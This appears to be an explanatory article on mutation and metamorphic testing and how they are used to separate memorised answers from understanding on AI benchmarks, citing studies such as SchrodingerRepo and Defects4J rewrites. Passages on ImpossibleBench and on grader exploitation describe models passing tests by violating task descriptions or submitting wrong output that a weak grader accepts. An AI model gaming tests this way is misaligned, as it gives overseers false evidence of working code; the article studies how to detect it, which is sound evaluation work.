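# Mutation testing of AI benchmarks: telling understanding from memorised solutions

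## What is mutation testing?

Mutation testing is a software engineering method for judging how good a program's tests are. An engineer makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on all of them. Good tests should fail on the faulty copies. If the tests still pass on a copy, the engineer has found a kind of mistake they would miss. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a 1971 student term paper, and the usual reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

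People who evaluate language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text and code to produce both, have a related worry. A model may score well on a set of tasks because it can do tasks of that kind, or because it was trained on those exact tasks and their solutions. One way to find out is to change the tasks slightly and see how the score changes. Mutation testers have half a century of experience with making small changes on purpose, though how much of it carries over depends on the details of the method.

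### The procedure

A test suite is a program's collection of tests. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and fails if the result differs from the one the programmer expects. A common measure of a suite is code coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to compute, but a test can execute a statement without checking what it did.

Mutation testing starts from a program that passes all its tests. The engineer picks a set of mutation operators, which are rules for altering program text, such as replacing `<` with `>`, replacing `+` with `-`, changing a constant, or deleting a statement. A tool applies these rules one place at a time, and each application produces a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change. According to the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a useful mutant compiles and differs from the original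 on only a few tests. A mutant that fails nearly every test gives no information about how thorough the tests are.

The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. A test kills a mutant when it fails on the mutant and passes on the original program. For that to happen the test has to reach the changed line, the change has to put the program into a different internal state (a variable with a different value, say), and the difference has to travel as far as an output that the test checks. Mutants that no test kills are live. Sometimes the suite simply lacks the test that would expose the change, and the programmer should write it. But the survivor may also be an equivalent mutant, one that behaves exactly like the original on every input, so that no test can kill it. The mutation score leaves equivalent mutants out:

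mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The subtraction matters because equivalent mutants are common. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put them at 4% to 39% of all mutants. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no algorithm can identify all of them, and engineers often have to inspect the surviving mutants by hand or accept a score that is somewhat too low.

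### A small example

The lecture notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose the suite's only test calls `min(2, 1)` and expects 1. The function passes. The table shows three mutants and their results on that test and on a second test the programmer might add.

| Mutant | Change | `min(2, 1)`, expects 1 | `min(1, 2)`, expects 1 |
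|---|---|---|---|
| A | `a < b` becomes `a > b` | returns 2, killed | returns 2, killed |
| B | the `if` line disappears | returns 1, survives | returns 2, killed |
| C | `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | returns 1, survives | returns 1, survives |

With only `min(2, 1)` in the suite, A dies but B survives, because B always returns its second argument, which here is the smaller one. B's survival shows the programmer that the suite lacks a test where the first number is smaller. Adding `min(1, 2)` kills B. C differs from the original only in returning `a` instead of `b` when the two are equal, so its output is always the same as the original's. C is therefore equivalent and isn't counted, so the added test raises the mutation score from 1/(3 − 1), or 50%, to 2/(3 − 1), or 100%. An engineer who didn't recognise that C is equivalent would report 67% and look for a test to kill it, though none can exist.

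Even a mutation score of 100% depends on which mutants are used. The test `min(1, 2)` kills both A and B by itself, although it never executes the line `return b`. Another mutant that changed that line to `return a` would survive this test, and only `min(2, 1)` would kill it.

### The two founding assumptions

Faults this small look artificial. In SE Radio's *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024), Petrovic granted that mutants might not look like real bugs, but said they must correlate with real bugs for the method to make sense. The originators of mutation testing had two reasons to expect this correlation.

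Mutation testing assumes that programmers are competent and write programs that are correct or nearly so. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues made this competent programmer hypothesis precise in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Let P be the program, f the function it should compute, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f. Suppose that P passes a set of tests, and that every program in Φ either is equivalent to P or gives a different output from P on at least one test. A program that computes f gives the right output on every test, as P does, so any such program in Φ must be equivalent to P. Under the hypothesis, P is therefore correct. A finite set of tests cannot ordinarily prove this, but it can here because the hypothesis already assumes that P or a program close to it is correct.

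Φ is usually far too large to work through, so the method needs another assumption, the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues observed that tests which uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. If so, an engineer can ignore most of Φ and work with mutants that contain a single change. *Fault-Based Testing* gives a plausible reason. A complex change amounts to several small ones, and a test that detects one of them will detect the whole change unless the others mask its effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* presents the coupling effect as an empirical principle, with no hope of a general proof.

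Budd and colleagues did prove coupling for some restricted kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules stating which actions follow from which combinations of yes-or-no conditions. Such a table has at most two mutants per entry. Under certain assumptions, any set of tests that kills all of those mutants also distinguishes the table from every inequivalent table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules therefore needs at most 400 tests, although it has more than a million possible inputs. The proof requires each rule to trigger a distinct set of actions. Without that requirement, coupling can fail even in this very simple language. Budd and colleagues found two tables that treat one input differently but agree on a set of tests that kills every mutant.

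The competent programmer hypothesis has had a mixed reception too. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce note in *Mutations* that researchers had relied on it when assuming that mutants resemble real faults. Ahmed and four co-authors (2021) described past research on it as contradictory.

### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied the history of five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. From 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, they kept the 357 where they could reproduce the fault with a test and separate the fix from unrelated edits. They then generated about 230,000 mutants from the repaired code.

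The study used 480 pairs of test suites built from the developers' own tests. The suites in each pair differed by one test, which let one suite catch a real fault that the other missed. If mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, the better suite should also kill more mutants, and it did in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%). Coverage explains some of this, because a new test that executes new code will kill mutants there almost regardless of its quality. In the 258 pairs where the extra test executed no new statements, the mutation score rose in 153 (59%). Of the real faults, 73% had at least one coupled mutant, meaning one that the fault-revealing test killed and the weaker suite had missed. With coverage unchanged, though, a fault had only two such mutants on average.

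That left 95 faults with no coupled mutant, which the researchers examined by hand. A stronger or new operator, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type in a function call, would have helped with 32 of them. The researchers could think of no suitable operator for the other 63, or 17% of all the faults. Of these, 37 were errors in the algorithm itself, which the developers had repaired by modifying or rewriting it.

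Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and looked at the 194 faults that some suites caught and others missed. For 182 of these faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, with coverage held equal. Mutation score also tracked fault detection better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs. All five were written in Java and already had thorough tests, so the results may not extend to other languages or less thoroughly tested programs.

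Earlier studies were smaller and less conclusive. Andrews et al. (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. But as Just and colleagues point out, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults, and other researchers who repeated the work on that program with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

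The sharpest challenge since then is that larger test suites tend to kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so the two could rise together even if neither predicts the other. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, attribute the reported correlations to this effect. Other results support the use of mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study at Google, which found that tests written to kill mutants also detect real bugs in production systems, and a 2022 study that again found high coupling rates on an enlarged collection of Java faults.

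In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question for tests written by language models. They had 11 models produce 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, and found little evidence that suite size explains the correlations. Mutation scores were informative for comparing models if the models had been given bug-free code. Mutation analysis does not apply when the code already contains the bug, because it requires every test to pass on the original program and would therefore discard the tests that expose the bug.

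On this evidence, a mutation score is a reasonable way to compare test suites but a doubtful estimate of how many real bugs a suite will catch. It is weakest for bugs where the programmer chose the wrong method. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also cautions that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic or logic slips and too few algorithmic and data-structure defects.

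### Oracles and metamorphic testing

Mutation testing needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this an oracle, and it can be an answer key, a test suite, a proof or a person. In the `min` example, the oracle is the expected value 1. Mutation analysis can also use the original program as the oracle instead, so that any difference between a mutant's output and the original's counts as a kill.

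That shortcut can hide faults, as *Fault-Based Testing* inadvertently shows. The chapter's running example is a program that converts line endings between operating systems. One of the authors used it regularly and believed it was correct. They expected a test file with mixed line endings to kill a particular mutant, but the mutant survived because it and the original program failed on the file in the same way. Comparing the original's output with an independently known output would have revealed the fault.

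Often the tester has no such output to compare with. Few people could say whether a program has computed the sine of 1.234 correctly to 100 significant figures. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, checks a relation between two outputs instead. Since sin x = sin(π − x), the tester runs the program on 1.234 and again on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, even though the tester does not know the true value. The relation need not be an equality. For example, a hotel search repeated with a price limit should return a subset of the original results.

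Agreement between the outputs is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of a fault. For example, a sine routine that returned 0 for every input would always satisfy sin x = sin(π − x). Anyone who alters a benchmark task faces the same problem, because the existing answer key may fit only the original.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a grader, the tests or answer key used to mark the model's output. In mathematics, the grader may compare the model's final answer with the key. In programming, it typically runs a test suite on the model's code. The score is the percentage of tasks the model passes.

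Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when developers train on text from the public web, which includes benchmarks and discussions of them. Contamination alone does not determine how a model answers a task. The model may have retained nothing of a task it saw, or it may remember the solution and also be able to work it out unaided. The threat to the score is answer recall, in which the model reproduces a stored answer or program for a particular task.

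A score cannot by itself reveal how much of this is going on. Let r be the share of tasks that a model gets right by answer recall, and c the share of the remaining tasks that it can work out. Its score is

S = r + (1 − r)c

and very different models can arrive at the same S. One that recalls nothing and can solve 80% of the tasks scores 80%. So does one that recalls 60% of them and can solve half of the rest, and so does one that recalls 80% and can solve none of the rest. On new tasks as hard as the ones they could not recall, these three models would score 80%, 50% and 0%. The grader has only the output to go on, and a correct program from memory passes the same tests as a correct program from reasoning.

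The formula is a simplification, since real models can remember part of a solution and work out the rest. There is still only one measured number and at least two unknowns. Adding more tasks from the same contaminated source does not help, because the model may remember those too. Separating r from c requires another measurement, on tasks where the memorised answer is no longer available or no longer correct.

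## What could be mutated when an AI benchmark is tested?

The extra measurement can come from changing a task's wording, its correct answer, the code it contains, the grader, or the model itself. A variant is a changed version of a benchmark task. A meaning-preserving variant has the same correct solution as the original, apart from renaming or rewording. An answer-changing variant looks like the original but has a different correct answer. Researchers often use the vocabulary of mutation testing for such changes, which can mislead because a "kill" is a good result in some of these experiments and a bad result in others.

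### Mapping the method onto a benchmark

The table casts six kinds of experiment as mutation testing, including some that fit badly.

| What the experimenter does | Program | Tests | Mutant | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a task and keeps its meaning | Original task | The model | Reworded task | The model solves the original but not the reworded task (the undesired result) |
| Changes a task so that its answer changes | Original task | The model | Changed task | The model gives the old answer to the original and the new answer to the changed task |
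| Plants a fault in code and asks the model to find it | Correct code | The model | Faulty code | The model accepts the correct code and finds the fault in the other |
| Plants wrong solutions to examine the grader | Correct solution | The grader | Wrong solution | The grader passes the correct solution and fails the wrong one |
| Alters the tests so that no correct solution can pass | Correct solution | Altered tests | None | None: a model that passes has exploited the tests |
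| Trains a copy of the model on the benchmark | Clean model | A set of variants | Contaminated copy | The variants expose the contaminated copy and not its clean twin |

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, give a criterion for judging the fit. Mutation testing changes the program but not the tests, because it is meant to find out how good the tests are.

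Planting wrong solutions meets this criterion easily. A coding benchmark's grader is a test suite, and a wrong solution made by altering a correct one is a mutant in the ordinary sense. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) generated 10,303 such mutants of GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) to see how many faults a benchmark's grader would miss. Such an experiment directly measures only the grader, but a grader that misses many faults may also have passed many wrong answers from models.

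When the model has to find the fault, it takes the place of the test suite. In *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, Li and Shin (2024) show a model a description and a program and ask whether the two match. If the model accepts the original program, they pair each mutant of it with the same description and ask again. The score is the percentage of mutants that the model rejects. Requiring the model to accept the original, just as a test must pass on the original program, excludes a model that rejects everything but not one that guesses. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%, whereas a test suite that checks nothing scores 0%, so readers need to compare the model's score with chance.

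If an experimenter contaminates a copy of the model by training it on the benchmark, the model plays the role of the program and the variants play the role of the tests. Similar methods have been used on smaller neural networks. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes DeepMutation, which altered training data, training programs and finished networks to judge the quality of test data, and DeepCrime, which modelled its alterations on real faults. Panichella and Liem accept only changes to a finished network as clear cases of mutation testing. They compare training data to tests written before the program, so they regard a change to the data as a change to the tests. The contaminated copy still fits their view if the experimenter treats the finished original as the program and the finished copy as the mutant, and gives both the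 same variants.

However, this mutation is not small, because even brief training changes many of a model's parameters at once. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, so the experimenter needs several clean copies and several contaminated ones, and can claim a kill only if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. A copy that was trained on the benchmark but retained nothing would be like an equivalent mutant, and no variant could expose it. The comparison is worthwhile because it directly tests whether a set of variants can detect contamination.

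Rewording a task without changing its correct answer is a different kind of experiment, called metamorphic testing. The model is the program under test, and the two wordings are related inputs. If the model solves the original but not the rewording, the fault lies in the model. In mutation testing, the reworded task corresponds to an equivalent mutant, which engineers try to remove from the count. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on the premise that a model that can fix a bug should also be able to fix it after someone has renamed the variables.

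An answer-changing variant resembles a mutant more closely, because its correct answer differs from the original's. But a kill requires only a difference in output, so a model that replaces the old answer with another wrong one would produce a kill without solving the task. The variant is more naturally an additional test of the model, with its own answer key. Panichella and Liem call such changes, made to the data rather than the program, test amplification.

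*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) was inspired by mutation testing but alters the tests, so it fits neither method. For example, an expected value might be changed from 4 to 5 so that the test contradicts the task description. A correct solution then fails, and a model can pass only by violating the description. This helps identify models that put passing the tests above doing the task.

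### Defining "memorised" and "understood"

An experiment can distinguish memorisation from understanding only if both are defined in measurable terms. Memorisation is easiest to define by comparing two models whose training data differ only in whether they include the task. Let p₁ be the probability that the model trained with the task solves it, and p₀ the probability for the model trained without it. The difference p₁ − p₀ is what the model gained from seeing the task. If a model saw the task but would have solved it anyway, its success does not count as memorised.

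Some of the gain may be ordinary learning, since a worked solution can teach a method. So a model has memorised a task only to the extent that training on it raised the chance of success on that task more than on new tasks that call for the same reasoning.

Outsiders rarely have a version of a commercial model that was trained without the benchmark, so they look for indirect signs of memorisation. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and other issues from public software projects. They gave models an issue's identifier and a few fragments of its description, withheld the code, and revealed more fragments round by round. Human experts checked each reply for details that the prompt had not supplied. They distinguished between replies that named the right files or functions, gave the logic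 of the repair, or reproduced parts of the actual patch or its tests. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the issues, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The higher figure is harder to interpret, because a model with general knowledge of a popular library might guess which file contains a bug without having been trained on that particular issue. A model that reproduces a patch could have relied on memory to solve the issue, but it might also have been able to solve it without doing so.

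Another sign is negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. At each position it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Low values suggest that the model was trained on the text, but code in a very common style is also predictable, so De Koning and colleagues treat the measure as supporting evidence.

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) reason in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* that a model which understands a program should notice changes that alter its intended behaviour and ignore changes that do not. The same idea applies to tasks in general. A model understands a task, relative to a set of variants it cannot have seen, if it reliably gives the correct answer to the original and to every variant. The set should include some variants that preserve the task's meaning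 and some that change its answer.

The phrase "relative to that set" matters because a model may pass one set and fail a more demanding one, just as a mutation score depends on the choice of mutants. The definition covers only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside it.

### Five explanations for the same score

Several different things could lie behind a high score:

- **Answer recall:** the model reproduces a stored answer for that particular task.
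- **Procedure recall:** the model applies a stored method because the task looks familiar, whether or not the method fits. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe this behaviour in *MATH-Perturb*, a study of altered competition problems.
- **Brittle competence:** the model can do the task, but irrelevant changes throw it off, even on tasks it has never seen.
- **Exploitation of a weak grader:** the model's output is wrong and passes anyway.
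- **Robust competence:** the model can do the task and irrelevant changes make no difference.

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts. "Holds" means that the score stays close to the original score.

| Explanation | Reworded task | New answer, same method | New answer, old method fails | Original task, stricter grader | Impossible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Falls if the model no longer recognises the task | Falls, and old answers appear | Falls, and old answers appear | Holds | Does not pass |
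| Procedure recall | Holds while the task looks familiar | Holds | Falls, and results of the old method appear | Holds | Does not pass |
| Brittle competence | Falls | Holds if the wording barely changes | Holds, apart from any added difficulty | Holds | Does not pass |
| Exploitation of a weak grader | Holds | Holds if the grader is still weak | Holds if the grader is still weak | Falls | Passes if the weakness remains |
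| Robust competence | Holds | Holds | Holds, apart from any added difficulty | Holds | Does not pass, which is correct |

The table has no column for finding planted faults because that is a different task from the original, so the original score provides no baseline for it. Success at it would also not rule out recall, since a model that had memorised the correct program could find the fault by comparing the two versions.

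A small arithmetic task shows why one kind of variant is not enough. The task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which gives 5050. Suppose the grader is careless and passes any output that contains the right number somewhere. Five imaginary models all pass:

- Ann has stored 5050 as the answer to this question.
- Ben applies the formula n(n + 1)/2 to any sum of numbers up to n.
- Cara can add any series, but gets confused when the question comes as a story.
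- Dev prints every whole number from 1 to 10,000.
- Eve can work out the sum however the question is put.

The experimenter tries four changes. The first is a story in which somebody puts one coin in a jar on the first day, two on the second, and so on for 100 days. The second asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 60, and the third asks for the sum of only the odd numbers in that range. The fourth keeps the original question but accepts only a single number as the output.

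| Model | Story (5050) | 1 to 60 (1830) | Odd numbers, 1 to 60 (900) | Single number only (5050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Passes only if she recognises the sum | 5050, fails | 5050, fails | Passes |
| Ben | Passes | Passes | 1830, fails | Passes |
| Cara | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dev | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Eve | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No single column separates all five models, though each model has a different pattern across the four columns. The odd-number variant comes closest, because a wrong answer of 5050 points to a stored answer and 1830 points to use of the formula. But Cara, Dev and Eve all pass that variant. Cara fails the story variant, and Dev fails only under the stricter grader.

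Even Eve's perfect row does not prove robust competence. A model that had also stored the rule for odd numbers ((n/2)² when n is even) could pass all four changes and still fail on multiples of 3. A real model may also mix methods, recalling some answers, working out others and getting a few wrong ones past the grader.

Brittle competence is particularly easy to confuse with lost recall. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, give brittleness a number. They ask each question in many harmless wordings and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of these results has two parts. Some of it arises because certain questions are harder than others, and the rest because the same question goes right in one wording and wrong in another:

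brittleness = variance within questions / total variance

The brittleness score is the share of the variation in a model's results that is due to wording. It is 0 if wording never matters, and 1 if all questions are equally hard and wording accounts for all the variation. The score can be high even when wording causes few failures. For example, a model that fails exactly one in twenty wordings of every question is right 95% of the time, but its brittleness is 1 because all the questions are equally hard for it.

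High within-question variance can result from brittle competence or from a model being able to retrieve a stored answer only from the original wording. To distinguish between these, the experimenter can reword held-out tasks, which were created after the model's training data were collected. Brittle competence predicts that rewording will lower scores on these tasks too, whereas recall does not, because the model has no stored answers for the rewording to disrupt.

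### Do the founding assumptions carry over?

Mutation testing was founded on the assumptions that programmers are competent and that simple faults are coupled to complex ones. Both assumptions are harder to justify when the subject is a language model.

Budd and colleagues describe testing as eliminating alternative programs, which the competent programmer hypothesis limits to those close to the program under test. In a benchmark, the alternatives are other explanations for the score, such as the five above. Variants can rule out some of these, but benchmarks have no equivalent of the competent programmer hypothesis, so the list may be incomplete.

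Panichella and Liem make the more basic objection that an automatic training procedure does much of the programming, and nobody can say what the correct model would be or how close a trained one has come to it. Even a perfect fit to the training data counts as a defect, because it suggests that the model has fitted those examples too closely to do well on new ones.

The hypothesis is doubtful even for planted wrong solutions, where the mutants are ordinary programs. Mutants imitate the nearly correct attempts of someone trying to solve the problem, but a model that exploits the grader may submit something far from a solution. Du and colleagues found that a kernel that returned only zeros passed the official check on one problem.

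The coupling effect has better support in its original setting. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites experiments by Offutt in which tests that killed single-change mutants also killed the vast majority of mutants with several changes. The effect should hold for graders too, but only for the kinds of fault that the mutants represent. The check that Du and colleagues examined missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as storing a running total with too few digits. Even among simple faults like these, a grader that catches most of one kind may miss most of another.

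When a model looks for planted faults by reading code without running it, no wrong value reaches an output, so the usual reason for coupling does not apply. A large fault may be easier or harder for the model to spot than a small one. Haroon and colleagues assume that models which struggle with simple faults will struggle even more with difficult ones. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the coupling effect, which concerns what happens when simple faults are detected, not when they are missed.

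Even if the coupling effect held perfectly for reworded tasks, it would not tell an evaluator whether a model that passes single changes will also pass combinations of them. A model's failure on a rewording corresponds to a kill, so coupling would mean only that a model which fails on single changes also fails on combinations. If ten changes each preserve the task's meaning, the correct answer stays the same when they are combined, but the model may still fail. If each change had an independent 5% chance of making the model fail, it would pass with all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

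Experiments with combined changes give mixed results:

- Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of harmless changes to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the one small model they tried, Qwen3-8B, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the order of the two changes mattered.
- Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, tried all 1,296 combinations of four kinds of typing and layout change, each at six levels including none, on two coding benchmarks. Among the combinations that did the most damage for a given similarity to the original text, some used one change and others as many as four. A search limited to single changes would have missed some of the worst cases, at least for the small, older model they tested.
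- Chen and colleagues found no such compounding. They reworded the issues and renamed, reordered and rewrote the code, first separately and then all at once. The combined fall was 8.4 percentage points for GPT 5.1, against 10.2 for the four separate falls added up. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 11.2 against 12.0, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash 6.0 against 11.6.

Chen and colleagues' results show that a model's response to one kind of change reveals little about its response to another. Rewording the issue did not lower GPT 5.1's score, but renaming things in the code lowered it by 7.4 points. An experimenter who tested only the rewording would have concluded that the model was robust.

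The most important way to add complexity is to change a problem so that the original method fails. Success on simpler variants is little evidence that a model can handle such a change. Huang and colleagues made two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult mathematics problems, one where the original method still worked and one where it did not. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the versions where the method still worked, and 78.5% of those where it failed. The last set also needed harder mathematics, so even a model with robust competence might have lost some points.

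Scores on the simple variants, where the old method still worked, predicted how the models would rank on the variants where it failed, but not how far each score would drop. Of the 18 models in the study, the 12 that scored highest on the simple variants ranked in the same order on the others. The original scores give nearly the same order, though, so the ranking probably reflects general mathematical ability more than anything specific to the simple variants.

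## Do coding scores survive rewrites that keep the meaning?

Language models usually solve slightly fewer coding tasks when researchers rewrite the programs without changing what they do. In the two studies that looked most closely for memorisation, scores fell by 4 to 16 percentage points on well-known benchmarks but showed no consistent fall on newer tasks. Recalling memorised answers would produce this pattern. But in other studies, some rewrites also make the task harder, and some recent models score about the same after certain rewrites.

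Code suits these experiments well. The choice of names and most of the layout don't affect how a program runs, so a researcher can change nearly everything a model might recognise and then run the project's tests to check that the program still works.

### Disguising whole repositories

The recall test by Chen and colleagues had found signs of leakage on most issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has concluded no longer measures frontier coding ability. They then asked whether agents could resolve the same issues in disguised code. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it open files, run commands and edit code before it submits a patch. The disguise, called SchrodingerRepo, has four levels:

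- Level 1 rewords the issue. One language model rewrites the text and drops incidental details, another checks that nothing essential is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.
- Level 2 renames the project's files, classes, functions and variables. It works word by word, so if `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, the class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` changes to match. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay as they are.
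- Level 3 shuffles the functions and classes within a file, while keeping each definition after any others it needs.
- Level 4 restates the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

Each new name maps back to one old name, so the files on disk can keep their original names. A translator between the files and the agent shows the agent only the new names and converts its commands back before they run. It also converts the finished patch, which is then scored in the original repository with the benchmark's usual tests.

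Levels 3 and 4 change the code itself, so Chen and colleagues needed to check that the task was still the same. They kept a variant V only if

Pass_to_Pass(V) = 1 and Fail_to_Pass(V) = 0

Pass_to_Pass(V) = 1 means every test that passed before the change still passes. Fail_to_Pass(V) = 0 means the tests for the target bug still fail. Without this second condition, a model rewriting the faulty code might repair it by accident and leave the agent nothing to fix. Rewording and renaming don't alter the underlying program, so for those levels the researchers relied on the translator's rules and human review.

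The table shows the percentage of issues that three models resolved. Each figure for disguised code averages three runs with different random choices.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four | Actions per issue, original and all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 11 and 20 |
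| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 46 and 100 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell further, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage.

Renaming lowered scores more than any other single level, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash it lowered them as much as all four levels combined. The GPT models scored about the same on reworded issues, but this doesn't rule out recall, because an agent can still recognise the repository from its code. Reordering and rewriting may seem to have small effects partly because Chen and colleagues applied them only to the files and passages that the real fix touches.

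A renamed repository might also be harder to work in. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a class that handles database queries, and would slow down a human programmer too. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the full disguise to 110 held-out tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All 110 dated from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested on them. It resolved 17.27% of the tasks with both the original and the disguised code. The same disguise had lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points, so the difficulty of working with strange names seems unlikely to be the main cause of that drop. The check is small, though, because a proportional fall would have amounted to only four or five of the 110 tasks.

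Agents also did much more work on the disguised code. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash both processed about three and a half times as much text per issue as they did with the original code. More than 80% of their extra actions were for exploring the code (listing directories, searching, reading files and running small probes), and less than 20% were for editing and testing. The model that explored most also had the smallest drop in score, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

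One example is an issue from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Django automatically creates a display method for certain fields, and it was overwriting users' own methods of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method's name in the folder where Django keeps its database models, found the right file at once and added a check for an existing method, all in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the folder `db/models/fields` had become `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and the agent had to list files, search the source and the tests, and build a small reproduction of the bug. It took 217 actions to arrive at the same patch.

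The agent evidently did not need the familiar names. It may have worked out the patch afresh, or remembered it and spent the extra actions finding where it belonged. The run also came close to the limit of 250 actions per issue, and exceeding that limit would have counted as a failure even if the agent was on its way to the right answer.

Renaming makes it harder for a model to use a memorised fix, but also harder to use ordinary knowledge of the project. An experienced Django programmer knows where the database code is, which helps with new Django issues as much as old ones, so this knowledge isn't memorisation of a task. Testing new issues from the same repositories would help separate the two explanations. If renaming hurt performance on those too, general knowledge of the project would be the likelier cause. Among the held-out tasks, the extra effort was greatest in long-standing, widely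 used repositories, which suggests that general knowledge plays some part.

The disguise had a similar effect on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how a repository works. On 144 questions about three projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and renaming again caused most of the drop. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model took 43% more actions.

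### Repairing one function at a time

Agents that fix bugs in a whole repository can fail simply because they don't find the right file. De Koning and colleagues removed that possibility by giving models the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the error trace. They used the bugs from Defects4J whose fix lies within a single function. Defects4J is a long-established collection of 854 real bugs in Java projects.

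They applied nine transformations wherever each one fitted. Three of them replaced the names of functions, parameters and local variables with synonyms, so that `total` might become `result`. The other six changed the form of the code:

- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches
- turning an `else if` into an `if` nested inside an `else`
- swapping the two sides of an equality test
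- swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` becomes `b < a`
- writing `i += 1` instead of `i++`

All nine came from a set that people had rated for naturalness in earlier research, because strange-looking code might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Each model received ten prompts for the original bug and ten for the rewritten one. A prompt succeeded if at least one resulting patch passed all the tests. The table covers only bugs that the model solved at least once in their original form.

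| Model | Bugs | Original success rate | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

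Choosing bugs by their original results makes the drops look somewhat larger than they are, because a bug that a model solved once by luck raises the original score. De Koning's *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (2025), the thesis this research grew out of, instead used the same 401 Defects4J bugs for each of the three strongest models. Scores fell by 4.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

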